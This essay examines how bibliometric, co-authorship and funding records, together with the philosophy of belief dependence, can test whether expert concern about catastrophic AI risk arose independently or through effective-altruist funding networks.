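# Bibliometric and network measures of intellectual independence in AI risk research

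## The dispute and the three publication records

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including who writes them, which earlier works they cite and who funds them. Network analysis uses the same data to draw authors or papers as points connected by lines, then measures the resulting shape. Researchers have applied both to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent them from doing catastrophic harm. Their results bear on a dispute about the field's origins. Many well-known computer scientists now say that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Some people count that agreement as evidence that the danger is real. Others answer that a small circle of donors and organisations created and funded the concern, which would make the number of scientists who share it much weaker evidence. Publications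 are among the few sources outsiders can use to measure this kind of influence.

### Two accounts of the worry

People who hold the first view tend to present it as a list of names. The best-known list is the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word declaration that the American non-profit released in 2023. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the severest risks seriously. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign,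 collects similar remarks, including Hinton's 2024 estimate that the risk is above 50 percent. Such lists are persuasive because the people on them seem to have reached their views independently. Hinton, Bengio and Russell became known for their work in mainstream computer science long before effective altruism, the movement that critics blame for the worry, had a name.

The scientists' own recollections support this up to a point, and Hinton and Bengio both name a language model as the trigger for their concern. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton says he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". Then PaLM, a Google language model, explained to him why a joke was funny, and he concluded that it might be a better form of intelligence than ours. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly, Brown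 reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, because he had changed his mind about how humans and digital intelligence compare. Bengio told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and spent a winter and spring adjusting to it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

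Bengio also credits Russell, another of the three supposedly separate witnesses. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, found a blog post in which Bengio calls a book by Russell a turning point in his own awareness of the risk. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI takes money from Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, and from Effective Altruism Funds, though these grants don't show whether the donors influenced his argument. Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist and has no affiliation with the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind an earlier 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He did not directly answer her question about whether the ideas of those circles had shaped his views.

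Early signatures also attract later ones, so a count of the names on an open letter partly measures the influence of the first signers. Brownell describes an email that the Future of Life Institute sent to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the pause letter but declined to sign this second letter. Bengio asked Richard Sutton, another AI pioneer, to sign the pause letter, and Sutton refused.

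The main proponent of the second account is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. At the end of 2023 she argued in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective-altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014, and that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" was behind that year's headlines. She took the sums from public sources, such as the organisations' websites and a donation list that Vipul Naik maintains, and left out money for more immediate concerns such as fairness or privacy. Most of the half billion came from Open Philanthropy, which by her figures also supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. She attributes nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk. The institute's director told Brownell that it has had nothing from Open Philanthropy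 since 2020 and is not affiliated with effective altruism.

Her argument has spread. When David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was not organic, he pointed to her research, and Fortune (2025) put her total at more than $1 billion by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes much the same thing in more neutral terms, as a decade of grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously and created a pipeline of talent into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

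Weiss-Blatt's later Techdirt essay, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, adds the claim that the movement drew people in with global poverty and then led them towards AI. Her best evidence is what its leaders wrote to one another on forums. In 2012 the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, observed that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often come to accept them. This is good evidence about people who joined the movement, but it has little bearing on Hinton, who says he changed his mind because of a joke.

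The two accounts mostly address different questions. Weiss-Blatt's figures concern who paid for organisations, letters and careers, while the scientists' recollections concern how particular people changed their minds. Donors could have built most of the field and made the worry far more prominent than it would otherwise have been, even if Hinton came to it because of a language model. The accounts disagree more narrowly about how much of the agreement among researchers would exist without the money and the circle around it. A third account, which VentureBeat associates with LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, treats the alarm as exaggerated or even as a way for big technology firms to consolidate power. It surfaced again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According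 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many took his post for a gaffe or for fear marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Author lists and citations provide little evidence about such corporate motives.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It became organised in February 2012, when MacAskill, Toby Ord and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, and outsiders first knew it for malaria nets and deworming programmes. Its interest in AI comes from a calculation in which even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations that would never live, can outweigh any benefit to people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the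 campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgments about events without precedent, and that the method lets speculative disasters crowd out present harms. Supporters and critics agree that this reasoning leads its adherents to focus on existential risk.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's most important grantmaker. It grew out of GiveWell Labs, a charity-evaluation project, and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a priority area in 2016. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts Coefficient's grants to groups working on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024; Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Müller and Spielkamp cite an earlier figure of $336 million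 for alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems act on human values. The two figures come from different counts and should not be added together.

The question about independence arises more from EA's share of the field than from the size of the sums. According to Transformer, EA accounts for a small part of the world's spending on health or animal welfare but dominates AI safety, partly because it got there early. American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment work. Donors close to EA also pay for much of the training that brings young researchers into the field.

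Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the abundance of money has probably influenced junior academics' choice of subject. But where few other funders exist, researchers who were already worried will also end up thanking Open Philanthropy. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, was convinced of the danger by books he read from 2015 on, and received two grants totaling US$104,000 from an EA-linked fund in 2022. One of those books, though, was a collection co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and both men are founding thinkers of the same intellectual circle. Counting his grants would therefore overstate the money's influence on his views, while ignoring everything before the first grant would miss the circle's earlier influence.

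Even surveys of opinion can have ties to the donors. AI Impacts, a research group partly funded by Open Philanthropy and other EA sources, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and half of them put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

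### One paper, three records

Publications offer another kind of evidence, which an invented example illustrates. In early 2024, Ahmed, Brandt and Costa publish *Off-Switches for Software Agents*. The reference list has 32 entries, including Russell's book. A note at the end acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy and a stipend for Costa from a national research council.

The first record is co-authorship, taken from each paper's author list. A paper by Ahmed, Brandt and Costa ties each of them to the other two, and these ties have no direction. A paper with *k* authors produces *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties, so three authors give three ties and twenty give 190. A few papers with long author lists can therefore dominate a network unless the analyst gives each of their ties less weight.

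The second record comes from the reference list of *Off-Switches* and has 32 ties, each running from the paper to a work it cites. These ties do have a direction, and they point back in time because a paper normally cites work that already exists. But they don't show by themselves where an idea came from. A reference to Russell's book looks the same in the data whether the authors started from it, disagreed with it, or added it because a reviewer asked.

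The third record is the funding acknowledgement, which links the paper to its funder and to every other paper that acknowledges the same funder. Here it shows who paid Costa, but not which of the three won the Open Philanthropy grant or whether they chose the topic before or after applying.

### Five authors on a sheet of paper

The example also includes Dietz, who has written a paper with Costa, and Eklund, who has published only alone. In the network, each of the five people is a point, and a line, called a tie, connects any two who have written together. Ahmed, Brandt and Costa form a triangle, a single tie connects Costa to Dietz, and Eklund has no ties.

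A path is a chain of ties that leads from one point to another. Ahmed and Dietz have never worked together, but a two-step path joins them through Costa. A component is a set of points joined by paths to one another and to no point outside the set. This drawing has two components, the group of four and Eklund alone. A path marks a route that influence could have taken, but the drawing doesn't show whether any influence travelled along it or in which direction.

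The missing path to Eklund is just as easy to misread. Suppose Eklund's one paper, from later in 2024, cites *Off-Switches* and thanks Open Philanthropy. Eklund would have no links in the co-authorship record, but would be linked to the other group by a citation in the citation record and by a shared funder in the funding record. Someone who checked only the co-authorship record would report that Eklund is independent.

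Numbers taken from such a drawing are hard to interpret without a comparison. If Ahmed, Brandt and Costa work at AI safety non-profits, and Dietz and Eklund at universities, then three of the four ties, or 75 percent, join people from the same kind of workplace, which looks like a closed group. A null model is a randomised version of the network that shows what value a statistic takes by chance. The simplest one here keeps the five people and their workplaces and places four ties at random among the ten possible pairs. Four of those pairs join people from the same kind of workplace (three among the non-profit staff, one between the two academics), so the average share by chance is 40 percent. Of the 210 ways to place the four ties, 25 put three or more within a group, so a share of 75 percent or higher would occur by chance about one time in eight.

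That model also treats the triangle as three separate events, although a single decision to write *Off-Switches* together created all three ties. A stricter null model also preserves each person's number of ties: three for Costa, two each for Ahmed and Brandt, one for Dietz and none for Eklund. If no pair can have more than one tie, only the observed network fits those numbers. The model then predicts exactly the observed 75 percent, and the network no longer appears clannish. In networks of thousands of authors, many more arrangements are possible, but the choice of null model can still change how insular a field appears.

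Existing studies of AI safety publications use these tools to measure the field's structure and funding sources. None set out to test whether concerned researchers reached their views independently. Such a test would require the date each researcher became concerned and some account of whom they had read and talked to before then, and a collection of papers contains neither. Hinton's change of mind, the case people cite most often, is on record in interviews, but author lists, bibliographies and acknowledgements would not show that it happened.

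## What independence means and what it is worth as evidence

People who argue about where the worry over AI came from use "independent" in different ways. Some mean that two researchers did not get the idea from each other, and others mean that neither takes money from Open Philanthropy. Two researchers can be independent in both senses and their agreement can still be poor evidence, for instance because the same misleading experience convinced them both. Anyone who wants to test for independence has to choose among at least four senses of the word.

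Two people's views are causally independent if neither influenced the other and no third party influenced both. They are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth of the matter, learning one view doesn't help you predict the other. This probabilistic property determines how much a second opinion is worth. Researchers are financially independent if nobody who pays for their work has a stake in what they conclude. Their judgement is independent if, given the same reasons and evidence, they would still hold the view on their own assessment without a colleague's say-so or a funder's money.

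### How the four come apart

Suppose two strangers each ask the same new program to prove a hard theorem. It prints a correct proof because that proof was in its training text, and both strangers conclude, without anyone persuading them, that it reasons like a mathematician. If you know that this conclusion is false and learn that the demonstration misled one of them, you should expect that it misled the other too. Their views are therefore not conditionally independent, even though no tie connects them.

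*Belief Dependence*, by the philosopher Barnett, gives an extreme example. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that, in this idealised case, nobody misapplies. If one of them tells you that a chicken is male, you should be 90 percent confident. If a million tell you so, you should still be 90 percent confident, because they were bound to agree, even if each of them discovered the method alone. Dawn instead uses head movements, which are also right 90 percent of the time, and she says the chicken is female. Barnett concludes that you should now think male and female equally likely, even though millions of people say male and only Dawn says female.

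Agreement between people with ties can still be evidence. A student who works through every line of her teacher's proof got the idea from him, and a network would show them as neighbours, but her agreement adds evidence because she might have found a gap if there had been one.

Financial independence is just as loosely connected to the other kinds. Tessari L'Allié's EA-linked grants ended his financial independence, but they can't have produced a belief he had already formed from books, though they may help sustain it. A volunteer who takes no grants is financially independent, but has no independence of judgement if they repeat whatever a favourite writer says.

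Careful judgement doesn't guarantee conditional independence either. Two reviewers who each analyse the same faulty dataset will tend to make the same mistake, and shared data raises the same worry in climate reconstructions. Conversely, if two students each copy unthinkingly from a different teacher, and the teachers have never met, the students exercise no judgement, yet their answers can be as conditionally independent as the teachers' own. Wright distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives, and values both because they bring more varied criticism and so make a mistaken consensus less likely. But Wright rejects Finnur Dellsén's proof that more autonomous groups are more reliable, partly because Dellsén equates autonomy with probabilistic independence.

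### What five concerned researchers are worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In an invented example, a certain kind of researcher has a 60 percent chance of becoming concerned if advanced AI, without further precautions, carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. One such researcher's concern then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

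Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, you multiply your odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 3 here. Someone who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, and one concerned researcher moves them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If five researchers are concerned and their views are conditionally independent, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, so the odds become 27 to 1 and the probability rises above 96 percent. If the other four only copied the first researcher's view, the combined ratio stays at 3 and the probability at 25 percent.

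The calculation assumes that you have counted everyone you asked. With the same invented figures, a researcher who is not concerned has a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or one half. Five concerned and five unconcerned researchers, all conditionally independent, give a combined likelihood ratio of 243/32, or about 7.6. A list of signatories leaves out the people who thought about the question and did not sign, so five names on a list do not justify a ratio of 243, even if the signatories never met.

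Most colleagues are somewhere between strangers and copies. One way to handle this is to treat each researcher's view as a noisy measurement whose average is higher if the danger is real than if it isn't. Assume that the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, that they all have the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *n* errors is then *n*σ² from the individual terms plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

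σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *k* uncorrelated measurements has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of opinions:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Under these assumptions, the average contains all the information the *n* measurements give about the danger, and the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to its variance. So if all the measurements have the same value, and one alone would give a likelihood ratio of 3, together they give a ratio of 3 to the power *n*ₑ. Five researchers with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 5/3, or about 1.67, and a combined ratio of about 6.2.

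| Correlation of errors | Effective number for five researchers | Combined likelihood ratio | Ceiling for any number of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 51 | 59,049 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The ceiling exists because *n*ₑ approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand researchers count as slightly fewer than two independent ones. Adding unconnected groups matters more than adding members to an existing group. Six researchers in a single group with ρ = 0.5 give a ratio of about 6.6, while two groups of three, with the same correlation within each group and none between them, give 27.

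ρ is hard to estimate. It is the correlation between people's errors, after allowing for the truth, and raw agreement is a bad substitute for it. As Barnett notes, two people who are each right five-sixths of the time will agree at least two-thirds of the time because they are both reliable. An analyst who used their rate of agreement as ρ would mistake their accuracy for dependence. The assumption of equal correlations is also crude, since real fields have some closely connected groups and other researchers with looser ties. For open letters, the formula is a rough guide because a signature shows only that someone's worry passed some threshold.

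The correlation can even be negative. Barnett imagines two contrarians, each right five-sixths of the time, who disagree as often as that reliability allows. Both are right two-thirds of the time, and exactly one is right the rest of the time, so any answer they agree on is certain to be correct. He concedes that the case is unrealistic and offers a milder version, in which two people have complementary skills and rarely go wrong on the same questions. By this reasoning, a researcher who has spent years opposing the effective-altruist circle and then comes to share its worry provides more evidence than another friend of the circle who shares it.

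### What a follower adds

Philosophers have argued for more than two decades over whether people who take their view from someone else add any evidence for it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other, and considers siding with the larger number. He objects with the case of a guru whose followers adopt whatever the guru believes. He then gives a version in which a small elite of opinion-makers replaces the guru, which is close to what critics of AI safety allege.

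His proof splits the joint likelihood ratio of two believers into two factors. Let X stand for the guru believing the hypothesis H, and Y for the follower believing it. Then the ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand factor is the guru's own ratio. A blind follower believes whatever the guru believes, true or false, so both probabilities in the right-hand factor are 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if the follower agrees 80 percent of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds evidence only if agreement is more likely when the guru is right.

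He describes two ways that can happen. The second person may bypass the first, like a separate eyewitness or a scientist with a separate experiment. Or the second person may hear the first one's reasons, look for objections that the first never considered, and find that they fail. Russell's book influenced Bengio, but Bengio's concern may still add to Russell's, depending on how he read the book.

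Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language review of the debate, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. People who defer to her may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so learning that they trust her ought to make you trust her more.

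The objection works when you are unsure how good the leader is. Suppose you think a leader is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. His opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A follower who can't assess the question can still assess him, and she defers to 80 percent of good judges and 20 percent of bad ones. Her agreement raises the combined ratio to about 4.6, and the agreement of a second follower, who assesses him separately, raises it to about 7.1. But no number of followers can raise it above 9, the ratio his opinion would have if you already knew he was a good judge.

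This is consistent with Goldman's algebra, because from your position the followers are more likely to agree when the leader is right. But it means that the algebra excludes fewer people. Anyone who signed the extinction statement because Hinton and Bengio had signed it would be in the same position as these followers. Such signatures are some evidence that Hinton and Bengio are good judges of the matter, and they are evidence about AI only for that reason.

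Jennifer Lackey (2013) goes further than Coady and denies that complete dependence makes an opinion worthless. As Barnett quotes her, an autonomous believer assesses the source's reliability, stays alert for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes, while a non-autonomous believer parrots the source. Lackey agrees that parrots add nothing, but she thinks this is because they are irrational and so were never the equals of the people they copy. On her account, no special principle about dependence is needed. Alves and Posselt illustrate autonomous belief with a food analyst, Abigail, who missed a laboratory test for gluten and accepts her colleague Catarina's result. The result had to fit everything Abigail knows about such tests, so on Lackey's view her agreement counts for something.

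Barnett's chicken example is a reply to this. The people who go by the strut are all rational, equally skilled and equally well informed, yet the millionth person's opinion adds nothing to the first's, so irrationality can't be the explanation. Barnett instead proposes that an opinion is completely dependent on an earlier one if, given the earlier one, you could have been certain in advance that the second person would share it. He applies this test to a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth, who is right five-sixths of the time. If Chad checks her answers but never changes one, his agreement adds nothing. If he has a 50 percent chance of catching and correcting a mistake, and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement raises your confidence in the shared answer from about 83 to about 91 percent. Agreement between two students of Beth's ability who worked independently would raise it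 to about 96 percent.

Lackey is therefore right about people who might have disagreed, and her autonomous believers are often such people. But checking adds evidence only if it could have changed the outcome, and even the possibility of disagreement isn't enough. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer on a six and copies her otherwise. His answer is unpredictable and right more often than not, but it adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers, because the die has no connection to the truth. To add evidence, he would have to be more likely to disagree with Beth when she is wrong than when she is right, which is Goldman's condition again.

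Barnett suggests asking how likely a person persuaded by an argument would have been to accept it if it had been good, and how likely if it had been bad. These questions suit the AI case better than asking whether two researchers know each other. Sutton and Brena each refused to sign an open letter when asked, which counts against the picture of a guru with slavish followers. Their refusals don't show that people refuse more often when the case for worry is weak, which would be much harder to establish.

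Both sides in the dispute over AI tend to assume that the other has to prove its point. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should presume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it. Goldman rejected this as a general rule because people who work in the same field often learn from the same third person. He allows a presumption of partial independence among scientists who can be expected to criticise one another. On that view, people who cite the list of worried scientists should not multiply likelihood ratios as if the scientists' opinions were fully independent, and critics can't treat the whole list as one opinion just because the scientists have an acquaintance in common.

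### When everyone sees the same evidence

Even researchers who think for themselves and never speak to one another share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, study the consequences using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They start from Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes are conditionally independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

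Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that votes are conditionally independent if no opinion causes another and the truth is the only cause that the opinions share. These conditions rarely hold in practice. Sunny weather may make every juror more lenient, and then one juror's "innocent" vote makes another's more likely, even if you already know whether the defendant did it. Doctors who all rely on one pregnancy test will all be wrong when it gives a false negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold fixed every cause that the opinions share, along with the truth. Opinions that don't influence one another are then usually independent, but the jury theorem no longer implies that a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

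To see why, call a question easy if the shared circumstances point people towards the truth, and hard if they mislead. Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, above one half, on easy questions and 1 − *p* on hard ones. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the proportion of easy questions. With *p* = 0.6 and 80 percent of questions easy, one person is right 56 percent of the time, and the majority of a very large group is right almost 80 percent of the time, never more. The paper also warns that the benefit of numbers is fragile. If 80 percent of questions are still easy, but people are right 90 percent of the time on easy questions and 49 percent on hard ones, one person is right almost 82 percent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of a very large group.

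Researchers who think about catastrophe from AI draw on a narrow range of evidence. Hinton and Bengio, for instance, were both alarmed by language models trained on large amounts of text. Fluent text could lead many experts who have never met to overrate such systems, and long experience with weaker programs could lead many sceptics to underrate them. A network with no ties among these people would not rule out either error.

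The theorem also requires that opinions don't cause the outcomes they are about. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a bank run that happens because people predicted it. Worry about AI could have the opposite effect, since worried researchers may build safer systems or persuade governments to act. That is why the hypothesis in the arithmetic above concerned the risk without further precautions. Surveys and open letters don't always make that condition explicit, so two signatories may be agreeing to different claims.

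In the diagrams, a funder that supports several researchers may be a common cause of their opinions, like the weather in the jury room. Funding can also lower the likelihood ratio of each individual opinion. Suppose that a funder's expectations raise a researcher's chance of voicing concern from 60 to 80 percent if the danger is real, and from 20 to 60 percent if it isn't. The ratio drops from 3 to 1.33, so the researcher's concern is much weaker evidence of danger, even if nobody else takes the funder's money.

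Goldman cites a 1999 study of published papers on new cancer drugs as evidence that such pressures are real. Among studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The comparison doesn't show how the gap arose, since companies might sponsor research mainly on drugs that already look promising. In AI safety, it is just as hard to tell whether funders influence researchers' views or choose researchers who already agree with them. The study also concerns commercial sponsors, while the donors in the AI dispute are philanthropists with a cause. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funds, because a layperson who consults other experts in the field will encounter the same bias. Both the AI safety community and the rest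 of AI research compete for money, so this concern applies to reassuring experts as well as alarmed ones.

### What publication records can reach

Network measures describe ties between people, but the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether they formed a particular opinion independently. Barnett stresses that two people may be dependent on one question and independent on another. In the invented example, Ahmed could have learned everything she believes about off-switches from Costa and still have worried about extinction for years before they met. A co-authorship tie between them wouldn't show this difference. The table shows what each record could contribute if an analyst knew the dates and could identify the authors' views. None of the records measures independence of judgement directly, because that depends on what a person would have concluded in circumstances that never arose.

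| Record | Causal independence | Conditional independence | Financial independence | Independence of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Evidence of contact, which counts against it; a missing tie leaves conversations and reading open | Indirect: joint work makes shared errors more likely, but the size of ρ remains unknown | None without other sources | Not directly |
| Citation | Evidence that a named work was available to the authors, with no proof that it changed their minds | Indirect: shared references may point to shared evidence | None | Not directly; the text may show that an author checked the argument |
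| Funding acknowledgement | Evidence of a possible third-party influence | Indirect: a shared funder may push several views the same way | Direct, but only for the money that the paper names | Not directly; a view that predates the grant is a clue, and the date has to come from elsewhere |

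## Co-authorship networks of AI safety research

Two recent studies have drawn co-authorship networks of AI safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a split between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that deals with present harms such as discriminatory algorithms. A group of PhD students at Columbia University asked which people and institutions connect the safety field. Neither study records who has ties to effective altruism. Anyone measuring those ties would probably start from the studies' data and methods, and would run into the same problems.

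### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of the main machine learning and natural language processing conferences, plus three smaller ones on ethics, fairness and secure machine learning. They excluded preprints. They then compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.

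Keyword lists alone produced too many false positives. On 225 papers that the two researchers had sorted by hand, the lists caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 percent. So they added a second filter, using Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read each title and abstract and judge whether the paper's main contribution belonged to either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

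The language model filtered the papers, but keyword matches determined whether each one counted as safety or ethics. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety terms. A score of 1 is "pure" safety, 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". Authors are scored the same way on all their papers combined. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "loss of control", but also "validation", "explainability" and "human feedback". A "pure" safety author may therefore never have written about catastrophe, so the label is a poor proxy for "concerned researcher".

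AI ethics and AI safety also share vocabulary. For example, "transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified papers by source instead of by keyword. It took 1,770 ethics papers from two ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and a list of labs and researchers. It found that papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The study compared topics and did not examine co-authorship.

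Roytburg and Miller limited the author network to people with at least two papers in the corpus, because it was otherwise too sparse to analyse. That left 4,564 authors, 22 percent of the total. Of these, 51 percent have a mixed score, meaning that the scoring cannot place them on either side, compared with about 9 percent of single-paper authors. The share is higher because people who publish more have more chances to match a keyword from the other list.

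### Rebuilding the 83 percent

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties join people in the same group, a measure called homophily. Among ties that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent are with another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2 percent.

These percentages determine the mix of ties in the network. If *m* is the share of ties that cross between the groups, the safety–safety share is 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 times *m*, because 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties stay inside safety. By the same reasoning, the ethics–ethics share is 2.14 times *m*. The three shares add up to 1, so *m* is 1/5.92, or 16.9 percent. About 47 percent of ties then join two safety authors and 36 percent join two ethics authors. Together they make 83.1 percent, which matches the reported total.

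The agreement shows how Roytburg and Miller count ties. They also report these percentages for a network whose nodes are papers, and for both networks after removing the best-connected authors. The same calculation reproduces all ten of their overall figures to within a tenth of a percentage point. It works only if every tie is counted as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or a single kind of cross-group tie, with no separate category for the mixed authors, who make up half the network.

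It is unclear how the homophily figure treats people who have written on both safety and ethics, and the preprint's appendix has a heading for homophily with no text under it. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as ties between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own definitions that can't be right. Any paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would match at least one field's keywords, so one of the two would no longer count as pure. If the count had included only pure authors, homophily would have been 100 percent.

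The 16.9 percent of ties that cross between groups must therefore involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the side they leaned towards. Someone with 55 percent safety matches would then count as a safety author, and writing with someone at 45 percent would create a cross-group tie. If every tie with a mixed author had counted as cross-group instead, half the people in the network would hold about a sixth of its ties or fewer, which is unlikely because that half tends to publish more. The version of the paper published in July 2026 links to the code and data, so a reader could settle the question.

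### What chance would give

The assortativity coefficient corrects homophily for chance. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it, for ties without a direction, as

*r* = (Σ*e*ᵢᵢ − Σ*a*ᵢ²) / (1 − Σ*a*ᵢ²)

Here *e*ᵢᵢ is the share of ties that join two members of group *i*, so Σ*e*ᵢᵢ is the homophily. Every tie has two ends, and *a*ᵢ is the share of all ends that belong to group *i*. Joining ends at random would put a share Σ*a*ᵢ² of the ties within a group. The coefficient is 0 when homophily equals that chance level, 1 when every tie stays inside a group, and negative when people mix with the other group more than they would by chance.

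In the invented network of five authors, homophily was 75 percent. The non-profit staff hold seven of the eight tie ends, and Dietz, at a university, holds one. Chance gives (7/8)² + (1/8)², or 78 percent, so *r* is slightly negative, at −1/7. (The formula allows an author to pair with themselves, which distorts tiny networks and hardly matters in large ones.)

In Roytburg and Miller's network, safety authors account for 55 percent of the tie ends and ethics authors for 45 percent. Random mixing would put about 51 percent of ties within a group, which makes *r* about 0.66. This value is calculated here from the published percentages because the paper gives no assortativity coefficient. It is high compared with other networks. Newman calculates 0.62 for sexual partners grouped by race in a 1992 San Francisco survey. Pepe and Rodriguez (2009), in *Collaboration in sensor network research*,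 studied 291 authors around a Californian research centre and found 0.54 when they grouped people by university and 0.47 by department.

Some of the 0.66, however, comes from the labelling, because the papers that determine an author's label also create the co-authorship ties. Suppose each paper is randomly assigned to safety or ethics with equal probability, and two authors have written two papers each, one of them together. Each author takes the label of most of their papers, with an even split settled at random. An author's other paper matches the joint one half the time, and half of the remaining cases are settled in favour of the joint paper's label, so each author has a three-in-four chance of taking that label. The two therefore share a label 62.5 percent of the time (9/16 + 1/16), against 50 percent if their labels were independent. This gives an *r* of 0.25 even though nobody in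 the example prefers co-authors of their own kind.

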